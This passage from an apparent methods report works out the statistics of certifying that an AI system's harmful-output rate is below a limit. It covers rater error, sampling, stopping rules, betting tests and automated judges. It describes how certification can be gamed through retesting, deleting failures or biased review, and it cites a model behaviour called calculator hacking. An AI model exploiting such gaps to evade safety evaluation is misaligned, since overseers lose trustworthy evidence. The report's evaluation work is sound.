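One solution is to compare the observed rate of flags with the rate expected from a system at the limit. Following Feng and colleagues, let TPR (true positive rate) be the raters' sensitivity and FPR (false positive rate) their false alarm rate. At the limit, a share α of the outputs is harmful and a share 1 − α is harmless, so

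observed rate at the limit = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α

With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, a system whose true rate of harm is at the limit of 0.001 has an observed rate of 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.001, or 1.069%. A system that never causes harm has an observed rate of 1%, which is only 0.069 percentage points lower.

To detect such a small difference, chance variation must be smaller still. For 95% confidence, the observed rate has to fall 1.645 standard errors below 1.069%, and a harmless system does this half the time when

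1.645 × √(0.01069 × 0.98931 / n) = 0.00069

Solving for *n* gives about 60,000 outputs. In a sample of that size, a harmless system produces about 600 flags on average, and a system at the limit produces about 640. Judging each output once would cost $12,000 and give the harmless system only an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 134,000 outputs.

This calculation also assumes that the project knows the false alarm rate exactly. Suppose it assumes 1% and the true rate is 0.9%. A system with a harm rate of 0.145% will then produce flags at a rate of 1%, which is what the project expects from a harmless system. It will pass half the time, although it exceeds the limit by almost half. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which works out how many positive tests to allow in surveys for another tapeworm, describes the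 same problem. If health officials overestimate the test's false alarm rate, they allow too many positives and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

Feng and colleagues protect against this by estimating both error rates on a smaller set of outputs with trusted labels. They then lower the passing mark to allow for the uncertainty:

passing mark = α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ )

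Here α′ is the estimated observed rate at the limit, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs with trusted labels. The last term dominates when harm is rare. If the project estimates a 1% false alarm rate from 1,000 harmless outputs, a harmless system passes only about 5% of the time, however many other outputs the raters judge. Feng and colleagues developed the method for automated judges, whose error rates raise further questions. They illustrate it with a limit of 25%, where a small uncertainty about the false alarm rate has little effect, so their results provide little evidence about limits near 1 in 1,000.

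### Reviewing the flags

In veterinary surveys, authorities usually avoid this problem by investigating every positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false. Meletis and colleagues explain that this follow-up lets authorities treat specificity as perfect. Without it, small samples may not work. In *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation*, with a design prevalence of 1% and the lowest test sensitivity considered, researchers could calculate how many birds to sample only by assuming perfect specificity.

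A safety project can likewise send each flagged output to an expert and count only the harms the expert confirms. If the expert never confirms a false alarm, the false alarm rate of the whole procedure is zero, so the zero-failure formula applies again. The project then needs 4,279 outputs instead of 60,000. A harmless system will produce about 43 flags, which take about seven hours to review at ten minutes each.

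Reviewing only the flagged outputs would bias an estimate of the raters' accuracy, as it did for the diagnostic tests in the last section. It doesn't bias this test if the calculation uses the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the review. APHIS makes the same point about laboratory confirmation, which nearly eliminates false positives but also lowers sensitivity. If raters flag 70% of harmful outputs and the expert confirms 90% of those flagged, overall sensitivity is 63%, and the sample must increase to about 4,750 outputs.

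The review can also become the least reliable part of the certificate. A single confirmed harm fails a zero-failure test, so a developer has a strong reason to judge each flagged output harmless. If reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the real harms, the 4,279 outputs support a limit of 0.2%, twice the stated one. Reviewers should be independent of the developer, or at least not know which system produced the output.

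Reviewing flags cannot recover a harmful output that nobody flagged. In a sample of 4,279, a system at the limit produces about 4.3 harmful outputs on average, and the raters miss 1.3 of them. The larger sample makes up for these misses only if the sensitivity is really 0.7. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study when to stop testing for new kinds of failure. They require every true failure to have some chance of being checked against the correct label, because otherwise a labeller could consistently miss one kind of failure and nobody could tell from the data. Reviewing flags alone doesn't meet this condition, so a project still needs random expert checks of unflagged outputs, or planted harms.

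### More outputs or more judgements

Once an expert reviews the flags, extra judgements help only by catching harms that a single rater would miss. The numbers below are for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and independent raters with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99.

| Rule for sending an output to the expert | Sensitivity | Outputs | Judgements | False alarms for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
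| One rater flags it | 70% | 4,279 | 4,279 | 43 |
| Two of three raters flag it | 78% | 3,820 | 11,460 | 1 |
| Any of three raters flags it | 97% | 3,078 | 9,234 | 91 |

Having one person judge each output takes less than half as many judgements in total as using either panel. A project that asks three people about every output, because three is the usual number, spends most of its rating budget on outputs that someone has already judged.

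The result doesn't depend on the raters' exact sensitivity. Three raters together can catch at most three times as many harms as one, and only if no two of them catch the same harm. Asking three people about one output therefore never finds more harm on average than asking each of them about a different output. This holds for any number of raters, however their errors overlap, provided that outputs are free, an expert reviews all flags at little cost and the project knows the raters' sensitivity.

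Producing outputs may cost money too. If each output is an agent run that costs $2, and each judgement costs 20 cents, single judgements on 4,279 runs cost about $9,400 before expert reviews. Three judgements on each of 3,078 runs, with any flagged run going to the expert, cost about $8,000. Using three judgements produces 48 more false alarms, so it's cheaper as long as a review costs less than about $29. If reviews are free, it's cheaper once an output costs more than about 83 cents.

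Sometimes the project can't get more outputs. Suppose it has only 3,100 real conversations from a trial with users. A clean result supports a limit of 0.14% if each conversation gets one judgement, and the intended limit of 0.1% if each gets three and an expert reviews anything that one rater flags.

False alarms can make a majority vote worthwhile even when outputs are free. The majority of three uses 7,181 more judgements than the single rater, which cost $1,436, but it saves the expert about 42 reviews. It's therefore cheaper if a review costs more than about $34, which is plausible for a long agent run. A majority vote is more clearly worthwhile if nobody can review the flags. With one flag allowed, a harmless system has a 62% chance of passing when a majority of three judges about 4,390 outputs, using 13,200 judgements, but only an even chance when single raters judge about 60,000.

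Uncertainty about sensitivity is another reason to ask several people. With only one judgement per output, the project can't tell what the rater missed. If it assumes a sensitivity of 0.7 and the true figure is 0.4, the clean sample of 4,279 outputs supports a limit of 0.175%. With three independent raters, any of whom can send an output to the expert, the same error in each rater's assumed sensitivity means that the 3,078 outputs support a limit of 0.124%. The panel costs more but makes the certificate less dependent on the assumed sensitivity. It may be cheaper to collect extra judgements on only part of the sample and to measure sensitivity with planted outputs.

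### A blind spot in the certificate

The panel's advantage depends on raters making independent errors. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, each rater caught only 20% of certain medical harms, but appeared to have a sensitivity of 90% if the project planted no medical cases. Suppose the project uses that 90% to calculate how many outputs it needs for a limit of 0.1%, and all the system's harms are medical. An expert still reviews every output that any rater flags, or every output that a majority flags.

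| Judgements per output, by majority | Outputs the project thinks it needs | Total judgements | Limit the clean sample really supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,328 | 3,328 | 0.45% |
| 3 | 3,081 | 9,243 | 0.93% |
| 9 | 2,997 | 26,973 | 5.1% |

The design with nine raters per output costs the most and gives by far the worst certificate. The majority nearly always outvotes the one or two raters who recognise the harm, and because the project believes that the majority misses almost nothing, it also collects fewer outputs. Sending the expert every output that any rater flags would help, since at least one of the nine notices a medical harm 87% of the time. If no rater could recognise the harm, a sample with no recorded failures wouldn't support any limit, because even a system that failed constantly would produce one.

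The effect is small if the system produces harms in the proportions the project expects. If a tenth of its harms are medical, single judgements in this example support a limit of 0.11% instead of 0.1%. But developers remove the harms their raters recognise and have no reason to remove the others, so the proportion that raters miss may well rise from one version to the next. A sensitivity averaged over many kinds of harm is therefore risky to use in a certificate. It's safer to measure sensitivity for each kind and use the lowest figure, even though this requires a larger sample.

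Labels that are accurate enough for single outputs can still be too inaccurate to certify a low failure rate. Suppose a project stops asking about an output at a lead of four. If independent raters are right 80% of the time, 0.4% of labels will be wrong, so each label is about as certain as most projects would ever want. But in a sample of 3,000 harmless outputs, about 12 will be labelled "harmful". The measured failure rate will be 0.4%, four times the limit, even though none of the outputs was harmful.

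A rule that uses the prevalence of harm can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a project considers an output settled when it is at least 99.9% likely to be safe, and all 3,000 outputs in a sample just meet this criterion. Every label is "safe", but the remaining probabilities add up to 3,000 × 0.001, or three expected harmful outputs, which is exactly the limit of 0.1%. As with the 99% rule in the last section, a project that assumed a prevalence of 0.1% could meet this criterion without asking anyone, and its certificate would only repeat the assumption. A valid certificate has to use the error rates of the whole labelling procedure, and it can't assume the prevalence it is supposed to establish.

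### Which prompts the claim covers

All these calculations assume that the sampled outputs come from prompts drawn at random from the prompts people will actually use. Ausvet, which provides online calculators for disease surveys, similarly says that all its methods assume representative sampling. This assumption is easy to break. Volunteer hunters supplied the samples in the tapeworm survey, mostly from the part of the country with the densest populations, and no sample-size formula corrects for that.

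Many safety tests consist of prompts written to provoke harm. A system that passes such a test is not necessarily even safer in ordinary use, as Kaur shows with a simple counterexample. Suppose harm occurs only on a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test but very common in use. The system will probably pass the test, yet it will produce harmful outputs for most of its users. Unless something links the test prompts to the prompts users send, passing the test sets no upper limit on how often harm occurs in use.

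Kaur also found that prompts in two well-known attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. Kaur couldn't test how well they represent real attacks, having found no large public collection of those to compare them with.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to build a test from real use. The new model wrote the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model. The paper compares this simulation with an evaluation made of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Where the rate of a disallowed type of content later changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time,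 against 54% for the other evaluation. This is good evidence for using representative prompts, though it comes from one company's models and AI graders labelled the replies.

Even representative prompts did not guarantee an accurate rate. GPT-5.4 showed a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, a 21-fold error. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have met it in simulation and exceeded it after release. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, not to the choice of conversations. A sample drawn "as in use" therefore has to reproduce the tools, files and settings as well as the prompts.

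A certificate also covers only the kinds of use included in the sample. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, for practical and privacy reasons. A limit based on the remaining chats wouldn't apply to a company that uses the model to process documents.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies, as the rule of three predicts. But the rates predicted from WildChat were imprecise, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. To allow roughly for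 such an error, a project aiming for a limit of 1 in 1,000 could test against 1 in 11,000, which takes about 33,000 clean outputs even with perfect labels. That wouldn't be enough for agents, because for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest.

A project can test some prompts more often than people use them if it corrects for this afterwards. Li and colleagues, in their work on unseen failures, weight each result by the prompt's share of use divided by its share of the test. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of use and 50% of the test. A harmful medical reply then counts as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04 of a failure, and any other harmful reply counts as 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The project must know these shares, and every kind of prompt in use must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the test. Attack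 prompts written by hand usually can't be weighted this way because nobody knows how often users will send anything like them.

The outputs also have to be independent of one another. Kaur points out that many benchmarks consist of small families of prompts built from the same template. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the usual correction reduces 2,995 prompts to the equivalent of about 1,580 independent ones. Similarly, when an expert probes a system with a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole conversation counts as one trial.

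In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens when failures come in clusters. In their model, λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. If the failure rate is *x*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and λ equal to 0.5, a system passes 2,995 tests without a failure 22% of the time, compared with 5% if failures were independent. The project would need about twice as many tests to restore 95% confidence. For a chatbot, failures could cluster when the sample includes several replies from the same conversation, since a user who has drawn one harmful reply may well draw another. Sampling one reply from each of many separate conversations removes that source of clustering.

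## Stopping while the results are coming in

The sample sizes above apply to a project that chooses the number of outputs in advance and analyses the labels once. In practice, labels arrive over days or weeks and somebody watches the count. If that person can stop when the count looks good and carry on when it looks bad, the project may certify unsafe systems far more than 5% of the time.

### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

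A test's 5% false positive rate holds only if the project analyses the data once. Each further look adds another chance of a false positive, and a project that stops at the first favourable result never finds out whether more data would have reversed it. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, quotes figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. With evenly spaced looks and no correction, the false positive rate rises to 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an article that put the rate at nearly 20% after ten looks. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40%. Repeated looks raise it less because each one includes the data from earlier looks.

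Medical researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With ten looks, McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% each time keeps the overall error at 5%. Other corrections are very strict early and relax later. For three looks, the O'Brien-Fleming correction uses thresholds of about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%, so the last analysis is nearly as powerful as a single analysis would be.

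The simplest corrections require researchers to fix the number and timing of looks in advance. A later method, alpha spending, lets them change both, provided that the results so far don't influence when they look. That condition is hard to enforce in a safety project. For example, a developer breaks it by bringing an analysis forward because the first 500 outputs were clean.

### Retesting until the system passes

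A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test on 2,995 outputs. If the developer can draw a new sample after each failed attempt, the chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

Trying again is also cheap. If the system's true rate of harmful outputs is exactly at the limit, a developer who starts over after each harmful output needs about 19,000 outputs on average to get a clean run of 2,995. At 20 cents per judgement, that costs $3,800. If the true rate is twice the limit, the average is about 200,000 outputs, which cost $40,000. A large company could easily afford that.

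A project can make a similar mistake in good faith. Suppose it finds one harmful output among the first 2,995 and extends the sample to about 4,740. After a second harmful output it extends to about 6,290, and after a third to about 7,750. Each size would have been right if the project had planned beforehand to allow that many harmful outputs. But a system exactly at the limit now passes 7.6% of the time with one extension, 9.4% with two and 10.8% with three.

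### A bet against the unsafe system

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its stated error guarantee no matter when data collection stops. One such test treats certification as a bet. The project starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the system's rate of harmful outputs is at least 1 in 1,000. If the hypothesis is true, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the project is unlikely to multiply its dollar many times over. A large gain is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

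To set the odds, the project names a lower rate that it thinks plausible, such as 1 in 5,000. Each output multiplies its wealth by the probability of that result at 1 in 5,000, divided by the probability at 1 in 1,000:

harmless output: 0.9998 / 0.999 = 1.0008

harmful output: 0.0002 / 0.001 = 0.2

This is the ratio from Wald's test, applied to the system's rate instead of a single output. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average factor is 0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2, which is 1. At any higher rate, the average factor is below 1 because harmful outputs are more common.

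Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often such a bet can succeed. If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average, then

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1 / c

To see why, suppose the project stops as soon as it has $20, or after a set maximum number of outputs if it never gets there. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable, so the project's average final wealth is at most $1. If it reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those successes alone would push the average above $1, since its wealth can't be negative. This holds for any maximum number of outputs, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

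The project can therefore check its wealth after every output and certify the system once wealth reaches $20. The initial $1 grows to $2.23 after 1,000 clean outputs and $4.96 after 2,000. If the next output is harmful, wealth drops to $0.99, just below the initial $1. With no harmful outputs, wealth reaches $20 after 3,743 outputs, and each harmful output adds about 2,011 to the number required.

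The project can choose other bets, as long as it doesn't choose them after seeing the outputs they apply to.

| Rate the project bets on | Clean outputs needed | Added by each harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | No recovery |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | about 2,557 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 3,743 | about 2,011 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,987 | about 1,385 |

The first row is the zero-failure test. A project that bets on a perfect system gets its certificate soonest, but it loses its whole stake at the first harmful output and can't recover. Betting on a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 takes 748 more clean outputs, or 25% more than the fixed sample, which costs about $150 at 20 cents each. In return, the project may continue after a failure. A system whose true rate is 1 in 5,000 passes the zero-failure test 55% of the time, but it will eventually pass the betting test, after about 6,260 outputs on average.

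The bet works less well for systems that only narrowly meet the limit. If the rate of harmful outputs is above about 1 in 2,010, losses from them tend to outweigh gains from harmless outputs, and certification may take an extremely long time. A project that expects such a rate should bet on a number closer to the limit. It can also divide its dollar among several bets and add up the results.

Ville's inequality applies to a single pot of money. A developer who loses and starts again with a new dollar gets another 5% chance, just as with repeated fixed samples. If 14 attempts each start with a dollar, one of them has to reach $280 for the same overall guarantee.

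The outputs must also arrive in random order. Suppose a sample of 5,000 has 1,000 medical questions at the end. If the other questions are harmless, the project will reach $20 before anyone judges a medical reply.

### Wrong labels in an open-ended test

The bet relies on labels, so it controls sampling error but not labelling error. If raters catch 70% of harmful outputs and an expert removes their false alarms, a system at the limit of 1 in 1,000 appears to have a rate of 0.7 in 1,000. The bet is then profitable on average, and the chance that the system ever reaches $20 rises from 5% to about 26%. If raters catch only 40%, the system is certain to pass eventually, after about 19,000 outputs on average.

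Under the same conditions, a single fixed sample of 2,995 would certify the system 12% and 30% of the time. Missed harms weaken both tests, but they do more damage when sampling has no end, because the project can keep collecting mistaken evidence until it has enough to certify the system. As with a fixed sample, the project can correct for this by lowering the limit in proportion to the sensitivity. A project that bets against 0.7 in 1,000, with one-fifth of that as its alternative, needs 5,348 clean outputs instead of 3,743. Anytime-valid methods that rely on automated judges need a similar correction.

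In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a model refuses harmful requests and use the remaining uncertainty to choose which prompt to test next. They assume that a judge always gives the same label to the same output, and leave judges whose labels vary for later work. Their method also doesn't correct for a judge who is consistently wrong.

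### Failures followed by a fix

After a harmful output, a developer will usually change the system before testing it again. Testing may then start afresh for the new version, or the earlier failure may still count against it. Engineers faced this question with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case in which the operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations in which the reactor has to shut down). A simulator could produce realistic demands, and 4,602 of them without a failure would be enough.

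The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so any failure had to lead to a repair. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and give it the same test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient because it ignores the failure, even though it also gives no credit for demands handled correctly before the failure. They note that a system put through the test often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs anything.

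Their alternative assumes that the repair changed nothing and uses all the evidence so far. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and calculate how many demands it takes to be 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one failure the total is 6,635, wherever the failure occurs. A failure on demand 1,000 therefore requires another 5,635 clean demands, more than the original test. But a failure on the last demand, number 4,602, requires only 2,033 more, which is fewer than starting again would take.

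Littlewood and Wright consider that leniency undesirable and prefer another criterion. They require a high probability that the software will handle the next stretch of demands without failing. If it has failed *j* times in *N* demands, the uniform prior makes the probability of failure on the next demand

(j + 1) / (N + 2)

The first failure doubles the numerator, so *N* has to roughly double too. Under this criterion, every failure leads to a longer test than the one before. A confidence limit on the rate is less strict because it doesn't account for how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases.

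| Failures so far | 99% sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | About 99% sure of no failure in the next 46 demands | Same claim as the middle column, with partly stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The last column comes from Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so they ask only for the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges. They calculate the worst result that any prior with those probabilities could give. The table uses three ranges, divided at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and takes their probabilities from the uniform prior. The required number of clean demands rises about tenfold, which means that much of the confidence in the original calculation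 came from the smooth shape of the prior.

With some prior beliefs, a failure makes certification impossible. For the claim in the table, this happens if the boundary between the upper two ranges is above roughly 1 in 4,600. The failure rules out a perfect system, and in the worst case none of the remaining probability lies below that boundary. No number of clean demands can then show that the rate is lower. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too cautious by saying that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow. I find the tenfold increase more useful as a warning than as a target. Under the uniform prior, there is a 99.9% chance that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 before testing begins, and an assessor with good evidence about how the system was built could reasonably start from a more favourable prior.

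Littlewood and Wright's totals describe what an assessor should believe, but they don't limit how often the procedure certifies an unsafe system. If the repairs change nothing and the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the first criterion passes the system 1.0% of the time with no failures allowed, 1.6% with up to one and 2.0% with up to two. The cause is the same as with the extended samples above. Each failure adds fewer demands than the last (2,033, then 1,767), whereas a betting test adds the same number each time.

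Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that the assumption that a repair changes nothing can also be wrong, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault and make the software much worse. This risk seems greater for AI systems, since training a model to refuse one kind of request may change its replies to many others.

The betting test can allow for both possibilities if the project carries its wealth forward after each fix, up to a maximum of $1. If the first harmful output is number 500, wealth falls to $0.30 and the new version needs 5,255 clean outputs to pass. If it is number 3,500, wealth falls to $3.29, the project keeps only $1, and the new version needs the usual 3,743. If every version is unsafe, the chance of ever certifying one stays below 5%, because the rule never adds money. If a fix makes a safe system unsafe, the new version starts with at most $1, so its chance of passing is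 at most 5%.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise

A project may also stop because its estimate is already precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software that applies this idea to automated evaluations. The software comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A typical evaluation runs each test item several times, even after the results have become predictable. The software instead calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true score with 97% probability according to its statistical model. It stops when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, which is 5 percentage points by default.

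A second criterion covers evaluations that would take too long to reach that width. The software fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is almost flat, because more data would then barely narrow the interval. It applies both criteria to single items and to whole groups of items.

To test the method, Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, almost all with 2,000 trials, and recorded when the software would have stopped. Stopping at that point would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. The average score differed from the full result by 0.6 percentage points. Evaluations with yes-or-no scores, the kind that safety labels produce, would have needed between 59% and 84% fewer trials. This is good evidence that evaluations of general ability often run much longer than they need to, though Pilditch notes that all nine used much the same design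 and that smaller evaluations would save less.

None of the nine involved a rare event, since the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested low rates separately, with artificial data in which the true rate was 0.65%. The software has a safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is low. Without it, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the software continued for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

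The early estimate was probably too high because the model initially assumes that rates near 50% are typical, and 120 trials were too few to correct this. If the event were a harmful output, the error would make the system look worse than it is. But at the true rate, 120 trials would contain no harmful outputs about 46% of the time, and a project that relied on the raw count would then conclude that the system is safer than it is. This experiment applied the safeguard when the estimate was below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it.

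The larger problem for certification is that a narrow interval can still include rates far above our limit of 1 in 1,000. In a simpler model that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, 68 clean outputs are enough for an interval narrower than 5 percentage points. The safeguard requires an interval narrower than 1 point, which takes 348 clean outputs. A system with a harmful rate of 1 in 200, five times that limit, would produce 348 clean outputs 17% of the time. Stopping there would be sensible for someone who wants to know whether the rate is nearer 0% or 10%, but 348 clean outputs are weak evidence that the rate is within our limit.

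Pilditch contrasts stopping for precision with stopping to decide between hypotheses. The paper also cites the principle that a Bayesian conclusion doesn't depend on the reason for stopping. This is true of the conclusion as a statement of belief, given the prior, but it doesn't guarantee that the procedure will be wrong at most 5% of the time, as the totals for the reactor software showed. In Pilditch's simulations of scores away from 0% and 100%, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

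Other projects stop when finding more failures is no longer worth the cost of labelling. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts by labelling the inputs an image classifier is least certain about, and stops when the recent failure rate falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a failure. In one test this found 79% of the classifier's errors with 23.5% of the labels. The method suits a developer looking for faults to repair, but it left 251 errors undiscovered and gives no upper bound on how many there might be.

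The default rule also works badly when failures are rare, because it estimates the failure rate from the last 20 labels, so its smallest estimate above zero is 5%. Whether a developer thinks finding a failure is worth 20 labels or 100, the rule stops at the same point, as soon as 20 labels in a row contain no failure. If outputs are chosen at random from a system whose failure rate is at our limit, any given 20 have a 98% chance of containing no failures.

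### Who controls the decision to stop

With an anytime-valid test, the developer can safely choose when to stop but can still influence the result in other ways. Deleting one harmful output as "invalid" multiplies the project's wealth by five, which saves about 2,011 further judgements that would cost $400. The developer can also change the bet, revise the policy or fail to report an unsuccessful test.

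Registering the plan in advance prevents some of this. For a betting test, the plan should state the limit, the bet, where the prompts come from, how raters and experts produce the labels, when an output may be excluded and what happens after a fix. It can leave the stopping date open. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) did this for a test of whether language models treat Iraq's social and religious groups fairly. They published their hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and planned analysis before running any model, and they will record later changes in public. They knew of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that was registered this way. They have no results yet, so it is too early to say how well the plan will hold up.

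Registration doesn't reveal tests that a developer never registered or quietly abandoned. Ruling out the 14 attempts requires a log of every official run, including those that ended early, with the system version and the reason for stopping. Private testing beforehand does no harm if the official sample is new, because an unsafe system still has at most a 5% chance of passing one fresh test, however many times the developer has tested it.

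It's therefore better for an outside party to draw the sample, keep the log and apply the rule. That party should also commit to a minimum budget. Otherwise, an evaluator who wanted to block the release could stop after 3,000 clean outputs, when the bet on 1 in 5,000 has reached only $11, and truthfully report that the system had failed to earn a certificate.

Election officials already use rules like these. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they read randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result in place. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the idea in 2008, and Colorado has held these audits statewide since 2017.

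One common version uses Wald's ratio in the same way as the bet. Suppose the announced result is 55% to 45%, and the auditors start with $1 and bet against the hypothesis that the announced winner got half the votes or fewer. Each ballot for the winner multiplies their money by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop when they reach $20. If the announced result is right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, even in an election with millions of voters. A result of 52% to 48% takes about 3,800.

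The order of events limits what officials can manipulate. In Colorado, the state sets the risk limit and the counties submit their ballot records before the ballots are chosen. Officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the random numbers used to select the ballots. An AI developer could similarly submit a fixed version of its system before an outside party draws the prompts.

Safety rating differs from an election audit in two ways. Auditors can usually tell from a ballot whom the voter chose, but raters may miss 30% of harmful outputs or share a blind spot. Also, an audit that doesn't find enough evidence ends in a full count, which corrects a wrong result. Nobody can count all of a chatbot's future replies, so a safety project whose wealth never reaches $20 has to withhold the certificate.

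## Automated judges and the choice of which outputs people label

Certifying that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of human judgements, and a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. An *automated judge*, an AI model that does a rater's job, can label the same outputs quickly and very cheaply. Because its mistakes can bias the estimated failure rate, many projects now have the judge label every output and people label a random sample, then use the sample to correct for the judge's errors.

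### Correcting the judge with a sample

A widely used correction is *prediction-powered inference*, which dates from 2023. Feng and colleagues give its general form:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. The original version sets λ to 1, and later versions use the value that makes the estimate most precise.

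Suppose the judge flags 5.9% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 500 and find 25 harmful ones (5.0%), while the judge flags 31 of the same 500 (6.2%). With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 5.0 + (5.9 − 6.2), or 4.7%. The sample happened to contain slightly too many outputs of the kind the judge flags, so the formula lowers the human rate.

Because the sample is random, the difference in brackets is zero on average however bad the judge is, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the 500 human labels give about as much precision as 750 would without the judge when λ = 1, and as much as 990 would at the best weight, λ = 0.64.

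### How many human reviews a judge can replace

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a formula for planning a study. Let n* be the number of human reviews that the study would need without a judge, and N the number of outputs that the judge rates. R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. Rearranged, the formula for the number of human reviews is

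n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, a study needs 200 human reviews without a judge, and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human reviews give the same precision. At ten minutes per review, that saves about 22 hours. Further judge ratings hardly help, because the number of human reviews cannot fall below n(1 − R²), which is 200 × 0.30 = 60 here. The value of R² has to come from a pilot study, and a project that overestimates it will collect too few human reviews.

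R² falls sharply when harm is rare. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, R² is 0.52 if half of the outputs are harmful, so the judge can save up to 52% of the human reviews. If one output in a thousand is harmful, nearly all of the judge's flags are false alarms, R² is only 0.045, and the saving is at most 4.5%. A pilot on a balanced set would therefore overestimate the saving for outputs that are rarely harmful.

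Unless the judge is more accurate than the model being tested, corrections of this kind can't cut the number of human labels by more than 50%, according to a 2025 result by Dorner and colleagues cited in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026). Developers testing their most capable model will often have no judge more accurate than that model.

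### *Noisy but Valid* step by step

Feng and colleagues designed their certification test, with its corrected passing mark, for automated judges. People and the judge both label a small random sample, the *calibration set*. These labels give the judge's error rates and the passing mark. The judge then labels a much larger sample, and the system passes if the share of outputs flagged is below the mark.

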